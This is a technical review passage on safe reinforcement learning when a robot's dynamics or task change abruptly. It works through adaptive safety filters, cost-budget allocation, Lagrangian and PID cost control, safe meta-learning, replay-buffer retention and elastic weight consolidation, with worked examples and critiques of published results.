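The method keeps every model whose total is within a tolerance η of the best, and permits only actions that satisfy the barrier condition under all of them. With η = 0 it uses only the best-fitting model, and with a very large η it uses every model in the bank. *W* steps after a change, the totals no longer include any data from before it.

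In simulation, a drone had to descend through five gates, each with a gap of 84 centimetres, while carrying an unknown load that raised its mass by 30%. The wind reversed three times without warning. The filter had 11,341 models and a window of five steps, or 0.1 seconds. It brought the drone safely to its goal from all 26 starting points, as did a filter that knew the true dynamics. Three other adaptive filters succeeded in 88%, 62% and 62% of runs, but their models did not explicitly include the effect of the load on the controls. With a filter that always assumed the worst case, the drone flew out of the arena and never reached the goal.

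With 26 successes in 26 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 11% (95% upper confidence bound). Tests on real machines also provide some evidence. A small drone flying in wind from a fan passed an obstacle eight times without crossing the safety boundary, while the same filter with a fixed model crossed it in six of eight runs. A model racing car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres, and the fixed-model version crashed.

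The safety theorem has four main conditions:

- The bank always contains a model at least as pessimistic as the truth about the effect of each action on safety.
- The tolerance is wide enough to keep that model.
- Some action satisfies all the resulting constraints.
- The change does not itself put the machine in a state that violates the barrier conditions.

A broken rotor would violate the first condition if every model in the bank had working rotors. The second is hard to check because the model the filter needs to keep is unknown. Just after a change, the old model may still fit best, since most of the window predates the change. A wider tolerance, η, protects against discarding the right model in that case, but the main tests used η = 0. In further simulated courses, raising η from 0 to 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres.

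A filter can also widen its safety margin when its predictions get worse. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive conformal prediction, which sets the margin from recent errors so that future errors exceed it only at a chosen rate, here 2%. The paper proves that if errors exceed the margin no more often than this and a safe action is always available, violations occur on at most 2% of steps in the long run. For a machine that acts ten times a second, that could still mean a violation every five seconds on average. The tests changed friction, mass and gravity only between episodes, so they do not show how quickly the margin widens after a change during an episode.

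### Spreading a cost budget over the remaining steps

Both of these filters need data from the new task before they can adjust. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, a method that tries to tighten the limits before the change arrives. LILAC+ describes current conditions with a context, which in the driving tests consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the amount of sensor noise. It forecasts the next contexts from how often each context has followed another.

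LILAC+ uses the current and forecast contexts to set the minimum gap to the car in front, the minimum gap for merging, and limits on the time to collision and the closing speed. It tightens these limits further if it predicts that conditions will change faster than the agent has recently been able to recover.

It also converts a cost limit for the whole run into a limit for each step. If *B* is the unspent budget and *N* the number of steps left, the limit is approximately:

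$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \alpha R_t + \beta\max(0,\ \rho_t - 1)}$$

*R* is the forecast risk, and ρ is the forecast speed of change divided by the speed the agent can handle. The constants α and β, which are unrelated to the barrier function, set how strongly *R* and ρ affect the limit. Suppose an agent may incur a total cost of 10 in 1,000 steps and has incurred 4 after 600. It has 6 left for 400 steps, or 0.015 per step. If the risk and speed terms each add 0.5 to the denominator, the limit halves to 0.0075.

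An agent that obeys this rule at every step cannot overspend, because no step may use more than an equal share of what remains. But unspent budget carries over. If the agent in the example spends nothing more until the last ten steps, the basic limit rises to 0.6 per step, 40 times what it was. The filter would be very permissive if the task changed then, so a designer should also set a fixed maximum for each step.

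The conversion also depends on how the designer measures cost. If every violation has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, a limit of 0.015 forbids all violations, which turns the soft constraint into a hard one. To spread risk as intended, the filter needs a graded cost, such as the predicted probability of a collision.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide a budget in a way that suits a limit on the probability of violation. Their shield divides the remaining budget among the possible next states instead of the remaining steps. Suppose an agent may have a 10% chance of violation, and an action leads to a calm state with probability 90% and a risky one with probability 10%. The shield could then allow a 5% chance of violation from the calm state and 55% from the risky one:

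$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 55\% = 10\%$$

If the probabilities are uncertain, the shield uses the worst-case values from a set estimated from data. This guarantees the overall limit with high confidence, provided the true probabilities lie in that set. If a change raised the chance of reaching the risky state to 30% and the shield kept the same allocation, the permitted risk would double to 20%.

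### How much LILAC+ adds to fixed limits

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on merge-v0, a simulated motorway merge. The table shows averages over 30 runs under the strongest changes in traffic. The violation count is the number of steps with a safety violation.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits achieve 98% of the total reduction in violations. LILAC+ removes two thirds of the remaining violations, but its reward is 8% lower. That may be worthwhile if a violation is a collision, but stricter fixed limits, which the comparison doesn't include, might have achieved the same. However, LILAC+ had fewer violations than the fixed limits while keeping slightly less clearance from other vehicles, which suggests that its benefit doesn't come only from general caution.

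The reported standard deviation between runs is only 0.01 for LILAC+. If each run's figure were a whole-number count of violations, an average of 1.55 would mean a standard deviation of at least about 0.5, so each figure is presumably an average over many episodes. The number of violations in a single drive could therefore have a much larger standard deviation than 0.01.

A more serious problem for practical use is that the context detector reads the traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors, with delays and false alarms. The results therefore show how well LILAC+ chooses limits when it already knows the current context, but they don't cover the period after a change when the car hasn't yet detected it.

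### Comparing a forecast change with past recoveries

ASASC-NS, another method by Tomashevskiy, learns to recognise the context from recent states and actions. One neural network turns these into a list of numbers, and a second forecasts that list ten updates ahead. The distance *A* between the current and forecast lists measures the expected size of the change.

ASASC-NS compares *A* with *C*, an estimate of the largest change from which the agent can recover. To set *C*, the designer collects past changes after which the average violation rate over the next 1,000 steps stayed below a chosen level, and takes a high quantile of their sizes. The ratio ρ = *A*/*C* then sets the risk threshold:

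$$\tau = \tau_0 - \lambda\max(0,\ \rho - 1)$$

Suppose the normal threshold τ₀ is 0.20, λ is 0.10 and *C* is 2. A forecast change of size 3 gives a ratio of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.20 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.15. The filter would block an action with a predicted risk of 0.17, which it would normally permit. A forecast change of size 1 gives a ratio of 0.5, so the threshold stays at 0.20.

The estimate of *C* can be too high because it uses only the changes from which the agent recovered. If the agent recovered from 10 changes of size 3 and failed to recover from 90 others of the same size, *C* could still be 3. A safer estimate would be the largest size at which the agent recovers in, say, 95% of cases.

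When the same ratio exceeds 1, ASASC-NS can also subtract a penalty from the reward for risky actions, so that the agent learns to avoid them. Tomashevskiy tested the penalty and the shield separately and together, with ten random seeds for each setup. The table gives violation rates as percentages of steps, with 95% confidence intervals. "Early" covers the first 1,000 steps after each switch of traffic pattern, "later" covers steps 3,000 to 5,000, and "peak" is the worst 1,000-step stretch of the run.

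| Variant | Early | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.90 ± 0.69 | 8.40 ± 0.39 | 6.98 ± 0.54 |
| Penalty only | 5.60 ± 2.18 | 4.15 ± 2.67 | 5.98 ± 0.54 |
| Shield only | 5.10 ± 1.18 | 3.35 ± 1.67 | 3.08 ± 0.64 |
| Both | 4.40 ± 1.03 | 5.35 ± 0.98 | 4.02 ± 0.31 |

Combining the shield with the penalty gives the lowest early rate, but its interval overlaps widely with the interval for the shield alone, so the data do not show that adding the penalty helps. The shield alone has the lowest peak and later rates.

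The labels "early" and "later" are misleading because the traffic pattern switches about every second step. The 1,000-step early window after one switch therefore contains about 500 others. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows overlap with further switches and do not measure recovery from a single switch. Without either safety mechanism, the early and later rates are almost identical, as expected if neither depended on the time since a switch. Other tests used slower switching, but even the slowest had a switch every 100 steps on average, or about ten per early window.

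Two rows of the table also contradict the definitions. The peak is the highest rate in any 1,000-step stretch, and the early figure is an average over some of those stretches, so the early figure cannot be higher than the peak. But it is higher for the penalty alone (5.60 against 4.15) and for the shield alone (5.10 against 3.35). At least one of these columns must use a different calculation from the published one, so the low peaks are unreliable.

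The comparison also lacks a shield with a fixed threshold. Fixed limits accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the LILAC+ tests, so such a shield might produce much of the improvement here too. The results do not include the reward earned, so it is unclear how much the extra safety reduced driving performance.

### Changes that nobody can forecast

LILAC+ and ASASC-NS can prepare only for changes they forecast. LILAC+ uses the most likely sequence of contexts. If a change has a one in 1,000 chance at each step, the most likely sequence for the next ten steps never includes one, so the forecast speed of change is zero and the limits don't tighten.

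ASASC-NS has a similar difficulty. A network trained to minimise its average squared error would forecast the average outcome. If there is a 1% chance of a change of size 6 within the forecast period, it would forecast a change of 0.06. With *C* at 2, the ratio is 0.03, far below the 1 needed to tighten the threshold, although the change would be three times what the agent can handle.

The very fast switching in the main ASASC-NS test doesn't solve this problem. The traffic pattern has even odds of switching at every step, so the current pattern is almost useless for predicting the one ten steps later. The best forecast is close to the average of all patterns, and *A* mostly measures how unusual the current traffic is. That may be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't predict the next switch.

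Forecasts are more useful for changes with a visible cause or a timetable, such as rush hour, approaching rain or roadworks on a map. For rare changes, a designer can set the limits for the worst plausible change instead of the most likely one, though this usually reduces performance. It is also safer to let forecasts tighten the normal limits but never loosen them. The ASASC-NS threshold works this way, so the normal threshold still applies if the forecast misses a change.

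### When no action passes the filter

A filter may reject every available action because the machine is in real danger or because the threshold has become too strict. In the ASASC-NS example, a forecast change of size 6 lowers the threshold to zero, so even an action with a tiny predicted risk fails. The filter should then return to the normal threshold and select the least risky action that meets it. Könighofer and colleagues likewise recommend lowering the safety requirement where possible, since no shield can exist if no action is safe.

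If no action meets the normal threshold either, sending the policy's original action to the motors is a poor default. In the simulated drone tests of AL-Sunni and colleagues, filters did this when they found no acceptable action, and it preceded every collision by the three rival adaptive filters. A better fallback might have prevented some of those collisions.

A simple alternative is to choose the action with the least predicted harm. The shield of Kwon and colleagues takes the sampled action with the highest safety score when none passes. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a network to make this choice directly, by minimising:

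$$\|a - a_{\text{policy}}\|^2 + \lambda\left[\,Q(s,a) + \delta\,\right]^+$$

*Q* predicts the worst harm that will follow action *a*. A negative value means the agent can stay safe, and δ is a safety margin. If a safe action exists, the network learns to pick one close to the policy's proposal. If none exists, the second term is positive for every action, and a large λ makes the network favour the action with the least predicted harm. In a simple braking task, cutting the final value of λ by three quarters reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%.

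Zhang and colleagues tested this by pushing a simulated humanoid robot near a protected area, such as the space around a person. The robot learned to fall away from the area when it could not both keep its balance and stay clear. It stayed clear in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best alternative filter and 21.5% without a filter. In runs where every method failed, it went 40% less far into the area than the unfiltered robot. However, the harm predictions come from training, and the tests did not change the robot's dynamics afterwards. A robot with a newly broken leg might fall in a different direction than predicted.

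Designers can also prepare a sequence of fallbacks. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes that the robot first try to brake to a stop, then reverse to the last state in which it had a permitted action, then search more widely for a plan, and finally ask a human operator to take over. This order suits a slow warehouse robot better than a car on a motorway, and a human may need several seconds to respond. The proposal also assumes that engineers have verified the braking manoeuvre for every state the robot will operate in, and ice or a failed brake would invalidate that check. Designers should recheck each fallback against the changes they consider plausible. They should also report how often the robot uses each fallback alongside the collision rate, since a robot that constantly stops may be safe but is of little use.

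## Learning the new task within the limits

Backup controllers and filters can keep a machine safe for a while after a change, but the agent still has to learn a policy that suits the new task. Most safe learning algorithms adjust the policy in small steps that trade reward against safety, and an abrupt change can leave that trade-off badly out of date.

### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method turns a problem with a cost limit into an ordinary one by charging the agent for cost. The agent maximises

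$$J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$$

where *J* is the expected reward per episode, *J*_C the expected cost and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, the price of one unit of cost. Before each policy update, the algorithm compares the cost with the limit *d* and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

The penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that policies often break the limit during training. Proofs that the method converges have assumed that the weight changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe updates before the weight takes full effect.

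Suppose the limit is 25 per episode and the agent's cost has settled at exactly 25. A change of task raises the cost to 100, and the penalty weight must rise by 3 before safe behaviour scores better than unsafe behaviour. With a step size *K*_I of 0.01, each update raises the weight by 0.01 × 75 = 0.75, so the agent needs four updates. If each update uses 20,000 steps of experience, that takes 80,000 steps. At ten steps a second, the agent would be over the limit for more than two hours if its cost stayed at 100 throughout.

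With episodes of 1,000 steps, those 80 episodes exceed the limit by 6,000 units of cost in total. A policy that responds sooner doesn't lower this total, because each update raises the Lagrange multiplier by only 0.01 times the excess. For the multiplier to reach 3, the excesses must add up to 3/0.01 = 300, however they are spread across updates. If each unit of the multiplier cuts the cost by 25, for example, the cost starts falling after the first update but takes ten updates to drop below 30, and the total excess still approaches 6,000.

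An easy old task makes the start of the new one worse. The penalty weight on cost falls whenever the cost is below the limit, so after a long period below the limit it may have reached zero, and the agent then starts the new task with no penalty for cost.

A larger step size shortens the lag but can overshoot. At 0.1, the first update in the example raises the penalty weight by 7.5, more than twice what the agent needs. When Stooke and colleagues used that step size on a simulated four-legged robot, the swings in cost disappeared, but the penalty weight jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark suite, also states that a large step size causes oscillation and a small one slows convergence.

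### Reacting to the current excess

Engineers would recognise the price rule as integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\right)$$

Δ is the current excess over the limit, and *I* is the running sum of excesses, which cannot go below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. In the example, a *K*_P of 0.03 adds 2.25 to the integral term's 0.75, so the Lagrange multiplier rises by the full 3 at the first update. The agent still collects the first 20,000 steps of experience under the old multiplier.

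The proportional term fades as the cost returns to the limit. For the Lagrange multiplier to stay 3 higher with the cost exactly at the limit, the running sum must still grow by 300, so PID control doesn't reduce the net excess in this example. It does reduce the swings between violations and needless caution. To reduce the net excess, a designer has to raise *K*_I or set the multiplier by other means, such as restoring its value from a similar earlier task when the change detector detects a change.

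In the tests by Stooke and colleagues, the proportional term damped the cost swings across a wide range of step sizes, and the derivative term prevented overshoot. The tasks stayed fixed, so the tests did not cover abrupt changes. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian control on its own tasks, even after much tuning.

A large jump in cost can also inflate the running sum. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average of recent excesses, because the sum grows too fast when a policy starts far above a tight limit. But this average returns to zero once the cost stays at the limit, and the penalty falls with it. If the new task needs a lasting penalty to stay within the limit, the cost will settle somewhat above it.

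### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) doesn't carry a slowly changing price from one update to the next. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the limit:

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \hat{J}(\pi') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{J}_C(\pi') \le d, \quad \text{distance}(\pi', \pi_k) \le \delta$$

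CPO nearly guarantees that the agent stays within the limit at every update. It does this using a bound on how much expected reward and cost can differ between two nearby policies on the same task. The bound doesn't cover an abrupt change of task, so the agent may start the new task far outside the limit. CPO also caps the size of each update, which slows the agent's recovery. If one update can lower the cost by at most 10, getting from 100 to 25 takes eight updates, twice as many as the Lagrangian method needed above.

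CPO also needs a time-consuming search at each update. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods have matched or beaten it in benchmarks. Both kinds of method need a batch of experience from the new task before they can make their first correction.

### Training a policy that adapts quickly

In meta-learning, the agent does much of its learning before deployment. It trains on many variants of its task, usually in simulation, to find a starting policy that needs only a few updates to suit a new variant. Safe meta-learning also requires the starting policy, the adapted policies or both to stay within the cost limits.

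Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, train a starting policy to meet the limits on every task in the training family. They then adapt it to a new task τ with a formula:

$$\pi^\tau(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(f(s,a) + \frac{1}{\eta}\left(A_\tau(s,a) - \sum_i u_i A_{c_i,\tau}(s,a)\right)\right)$$

Here *f* is the starting policy's score for an action. *A* measures how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average action, and *A*_c measures the same difference for cost. An action therefore becomes more likely if it adds reward and less likely if it adds cost. The weights *u* set how heavily cost counts against reward, as λ does, but the algorithm solves for them directly at each step, so they don't lag. A larger η keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

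Xu and Zhu prove that if the starting policy is safe on the new task and η is large enough, the adapted policy is also safe and earns at least as much reward. The next step therefore starts from a safe policy, so the guarantee covers every stage of adaptation. They tested the method on three simulated walking or running robots and three collision-avoidance tasks, and report up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing than earlier methods.

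The guarantee reduces reward when the tasks differ widely. If a designer insists on strict safety, the theorem compares the agent only with policies that keep an extra safety margin. Without that margin, the theorem compares the agent with the true best policy but lets the cost exceed the limit by an amount proportional to the spread of the tasks. That amount contains the factor 4γ/(1−γ)², which is 39,600 for a discount factor of 0.99, so the bound is tight only if the tasks are nearly identical.

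Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, note that Xu and Zhu's guarantee assumes the new task is known. An agent that has just gone through an unannounced change has to estimate *A* and *A*_c from a little noisy data. Ni and Kamgarpour's own method works without this knowledge. Training produces one policy that is safe on all tasks and a set of candidates, each nearly optimal for some of them. On a new task, the agent starts with the safe policy and then runs the most promising candidate in a small share α of episodes:

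$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{safe}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{candidate}}$$

If the observed reward or cost differs too much from the prediction for the current candidate, the agent drops that candidate and tries the next. Otherwise, α rises towards 1.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that every mixture is safe with high probability, where "safe" means that its expected cost is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1.5, and the expected cost is 0.5 for the safe policy and 5.5 for the candidate. A mixture with α = 0.2 then has an expected cost of 1.5, but it runs the candidate in about one episode in five, and the candidate's expected cost is nearly four times the limit.

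The theorem also requires a lot of training. Its failure probability is at least 26 times a parameter that also determines how many tasks the agent samples. If that parameter is 0.001, the failure probability is at least 2.6%, and the agent starts by sampling about 48 million tasks. In Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment, the tasks were 7-by-7 grids that differed only in how often a move went astray, so they could compute the policies directly. All the methods they compared stayed safe on ten test tasks, and their own method lost about half as much reward as the best of the others.

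Other work uses the order in which tasks arrive. In *All-Time Safety and Sample-Efficient Meta Update for Online Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Xu and Zhu (2025) study task sequences in which the current task affects which task is likely to come next. They treat the choice of starting policy as a separate reinforcement learning problem, in which the state is the current task and the action is the set of starting parameters for the next one. During each task, a mask reduces the probability of unsafe actions to a very small value. They tested the method on a slippery grid, a swinging two-link arm and two simulated running robots.

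The mask makes unsafe actions unlikely from the first step, before any update. Like a fixed shield, it can still fail if a change in dynamics makes a formerly safe action unsafe. It also leaves a small probability of unsafe actions at each step, so the chance of taking at least one grows over a long run.

### Inferring the task from recent experience

Some agents adapt without retraining their policy, by working out the current conditions from what has just happened. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, call their method CASRL. It predicts the next state as the sum of two parts:

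$$s' = s'_{\text{prior}} + s'_{\text{disturbance}}$$

A fixed model, trained in a simulator under normal conditions, supplies the first part. A neural network computes the second part from the current episode's history, so its predictions adjust as new data arrives.

The planner considers many sequences of 20 actions and simulates several outcomes for each. If any outcome is unsafe, it subtracts a penalty larger than all the reward the agent could earn. It also checks each sequence against the fixed model alone, which helps while the second network is still unreliable. The planner ranks the sequences by the average of their worst outcomes, carries out the first action of the best one, then plans again.

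Chen and colleagues first tested CASRL on a cart that had to swing up a pole. The fixed model was based on a pole 0.6 metres long, with the pole and cart weighing 0.6 kilograms each. In the tests, the pole's length ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 metres and each mass from 0.2 to 1.0 kilograms. The second task was a simulated robot arm that had to bring medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, who moved forward and turned their head at varying speeds.

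Over ten random seeds per experiment, CASRL earned more reward and had fewer violations than a meta-learning method that retrained its dynamics model online. Checking plans against the fixed model also cut violations considerably and reduced reward only slightly. Across the methods, most violations on the cart-pole occurred near the corners of the tested range, where the dynamics differed most from the normal case. In the feeding task, they occurred mostly when the patient's head moved forward quickly.

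Conditions changed only between episodes, and CASRL started each episode with an empty history. So it never had to discard misleading evidence from before a change, as it would if the pole grew heavier during an episode. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CASRL as adapting to current conditions without forecasting the next ones.

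Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object that most safe meta-learning limits only expected cost, so an agent can still enter unsafe states. Their agent learns the probability *Q* of staying safe from now on, given its physical state and its belief about the task:

$$Q(s,a) = g(s)\left[(1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,Q(s',a')\right]$$

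The indicator *g* is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one. *Q* is the probability that no violation occurs before the episode stops, and the episode stops after each step with probability 1 − γ_h. If *Q* falls below a threshold, a second policy trained only for safety chooses the action.

Including the agent's belief lets it act cautiously before it is sure of a change. Suppose a robot at its current speed stays safe with probability 99.9% on a dry floor and 40% on a wet one. If it believes there is a 1% chance that the floor is wet, its overall probability of staying safe is 99.3%. At a 5% chance, that probability drops to 96.9%, so a robot required to stay safe with at least 99% probability would slow down, even though it still believes the floor is probably dry.

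In tests on the HalfCheetah runner, the agent kept violations near zero while earning competitive reward. Adding a Lagrangian penalty to a standard meta-learner reduced its violations, but they stayed far from zero. Li and colleagues left out three earlier safe meta-learning methods, including Xu and Zhu's, because they could not get them to perform well with the same amount of experience.

In the tests, only the reward differed between tasks, while the dynamics and the speed limit stayed the same. The runner's speed was enough to determine whether it was safe, so the tests did not show whether the agent can handle uncertainty about what is safe. The theory also assumes that the task stays fixed during an episode. An agent that has become almost certain of the old task may be slow to recognise a new one. If it gives the new task odds of one in a million and each step adds an average of 0.5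 nats of evidence for that task (the KL divergence), reaching even odds takes about 28 steps. A designer can shorten this delay by keeping the probability of every known task above a small minimum.

Two other approaches reuse earlier training. *MESA* (2021) uses stored data from several environments to train a network to predict risk, adapts the network with a small dataset from a new environment, and then uses it to guide safe learning. This roughly halved violations compared with earlier algorithms, but somebody first has to collect the new dataset safely. In *Safe In-context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Moeini, Kwon and Bozkurt add a cost constraint to agents that adapt through a growing record of their interactions, without changing their weights.

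Preparation works best when the new task resembles the training tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks and that one policy is safe on every task in the family. In their grid world, a policy that was safe when half the moves went in an unintended direction was safe at all lower levels of noise, but their theorem doesn't cover higher levels. An agent trained on different floors may have no suitable starting policy after losing a leg. If none of its known tasks fits the new data, it should switch to a backup controller instead of choosing the closest match.

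### Which experience to keep

An agent with a replay buffer keeps training on experience from before the change. It may learn the wrong dynamics from this old data, but discarding it leaves the agent with less to learn from.

Yang compared three responses on the simulated walking robot from the detection tests. The first continued training with the full buffer. The second cut the buffer from about 150,000 stored transitions to the newest 10,000, so new experience soon replaced the old. The third kept the data but restarted the part of the world model that predicts how states change. The second and third responses kept the policy and the network that interprets observations. The table shows the average reward per episode over three runs.

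| Change | Frames after the change | Continue | Discard data | Restart model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled gravity | First 30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| | Next 60,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Halved motor strength | First 30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| | Next 60,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

The robot's performance never recovered when learning continued unchanged, probably because more than half the data in the buffer was still from before the change when the run ended. Restarting the model eventually worked about as well as discarding data, but performance first dropped sharply while the new model learned from scratch. For safety, this early period matters more than the small difference in final performance.

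A milder change reversed the result. When gravity rose by only half, the robot that continued unchanged recovered to a reward of about 900, while the one that discarded data levelled off at about 716. Discarding the old data hurt because much of it was still valid.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied when the advantage switches. They compared a full buffer with one limited to the newest 10,000 transitions and one designed to preserve diverse past experience. The figures are average rewards over five runs.

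| Change | Full buffer | Newest 10,000 | Diverse buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled permanently | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Strength alternates every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Old data hurt performance after large, permanent changes but became useful again when the old dynamics returned. The diverse buffer did better than the newest-only buffer in every row, which suggests that a designer doesn't have to choose between keeping all the data and keeping only the newest. On a second simulated robot, though, the newest-only buffer did better after permanent damage.

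The newest-only buffer was also at a disadvantage because its limit applied from 40,000 frames before the change. Clearing the buffer once, at the moment of change, is closer to what an agent would do after an alarm. In a separate set of runs with permanently halved motor strength, clearing it once gave a reward of 425, compared with 288 for the newest-only buffer and 220 for the full buffer. When the old dynamics kept returning, clearing it once gave 312 and the full buffer gave 487.

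For permanent losses of motor strength, the break-even point lay between 40% and 50%. At a 40% loss, keeping only recent data reduced reward by 154, while at 50% it increased reward by 68. Yang and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simple model in which the agent estimates one number from noisy observations. Discarding data pays if the change is larger than

$$M^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1/w - 1/N}{\rho^2 - \rho_w^2}}$$

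Here σ is the noise, *N* is the size of the buffer, *w* is the number of recent observations kept, and ρ and ρ_w are the shares of outdated data in the buffer and in the recent observations. With *N* = 100,000, *w* = 10,000, ρ = 0.9 and ρ_w = 0, the break-even change is only about 1% of the noise. A neural network must learn far more than one number and needs much more data, so the formula shows which factors matter but does not give a reliable estimate of the actual threshold.

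The threshold also varies between algorithms. With another learning method, TD-MPC2, keeping only recent data made almost no difference after permanent damage (+8, standard error 15) but still reduced performance by 123 when the old dynamics returned.

Yang and colleagues also built a rule that uses the robot's movements to estimate how large a change was and whether older data were less relevant. It picked the better of the full and newest-only buffers in 19 of 24 recorded cases. A rule that always kept everything could also have scored up to 19, because the newest-only buffer was better in all five runs with permanently halved strength. In those five runs, the robot's movements showed the change within one episode, but the rule discarded data in only three.

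### Reward is not safety

Both replay studies measured reward without a separate safety cost. A response that restores walking speed quickly might cause more falls or collisions. Discarding data could also remove most of the agent's records of dangerous situations. If one transition in 5,000 is a violation, the newest 10,000 contain about two violations.

Chen and colleagues also had few unsafe examples, so they included some in every training batch, which improved their model's predictions in unsafe regions. After a change in dynamics, a designer could still use old violations to train the part of the model that recognises unsafe states, while using only new data to train the part that predicts movement. For example, touching a patient is still a violation after a robot's arm has become weaker. If the definition of unsafe has changed, the designer has to discard the old labels too.

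How an agent explores affects how soon it gets useful new data. Balloch compared eleven exploration methods and found large differences in how fast agents adapted. On a simulated walker whose thighs became longer, two of the best were NoisyNets, which adds adjustable noise to the network's weights, and DIAYN, which trains a set of distinct skills. These results also concern reward, and more varied behaviour may take a real robot into more unsafe states.

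### Continue, discard, restart or stop

The designer first uses the violation budget to decide whether the machine should keep learning in service. If the budget allows 100 violations and relearning takes 30,000 steps, a filter or backup controller has to keep the violation rate below about 0.3%. If it can't, the machine should stop and relearn in a simulator that engineers have updated to match the change. Under a hard limit, the machine should stop unless its protection still works in the new conditions.

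If learning can go ahead, the replay studies support the following choices, although their evidence comes from a few simulated robots:

| Response | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Continue with all data | The change is mild, the old conditions are likely to return, or a false alarm is plausible |
| Discard old data once | The change is large and likely to last |
| Restart the dynamics model | The model still predicts badly after training on new data alone |
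| Stop | Expected violations exceed the budget, or no tested protection covers the new conditions |

An agent often can't tell at first whether a change will last. If it archives old data instead of deleting them, it can train on new experience immediately and still restore the old data if the old conditions return.

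## Keeping old tasks safe while learning new ones

An agent that has archived data from an old task still has to retrain on them when the task returns. Until it does, it acts with a policy shaped by the tasks it learned in between. A robot that has adapted to a broken leg may therefore be as unsafe just after engineers repair the leg as it was just after the break.

Designers have three main ways to retain old behaviour. They can penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, keep training on old experience alongside the new, or store a separate policy for each task.

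### Penalising changes to important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC penalizes moving each weight away from its value at the end of the old task, and the penalty is stronger for weights that matter more to that task.

The penalty follows from Bayes' rule. Let *D*_A be the data from the old task and *D*_B the data from the new one. The probability of the weights θ given all the data is then:

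$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is minus the ordinary training loss on the new task. The second contains everything the network has learned from the old task, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on the old weights θ\*:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

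Reversing the signs gives a loss to minimise, and a factor λ sets how much the old task counts:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

*F*ᵢ is the Fisher information of weight *i*. For a policy, designers estimate it from *N* states and actions recorded on the old task:

$$g_{n,i} = \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\ \text{ at } \theta = \theta^*, \qquad F_i \approx \frac{g_{1,i}^2 + g_{2,i}^2 + \dots + g_{N,i}^2}{N}$$

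Fisher information measures how strongly the agent's action probabilities react to a slight change in one weight. The whole penalty is roughly λ times the KL divergence between the old and new policies' action probabilities, averaged over the recorded states. This is an approximation because this version treats each weight separately. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as a common simplification of the full Fisher matrix, which also covers how weights act together.

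Suppose λ is 10 and the new task pulls each weight towards a new value like a spring of stiffness 1. A weight with Fisher information 1 moves only 9% of the way, while one with Fisher information 0.01 moves 91%. But if the spring's stiffness is 100, even the weight with Fisher information 1 moves 91% of the way, so a strong enough reward can override the penalty.

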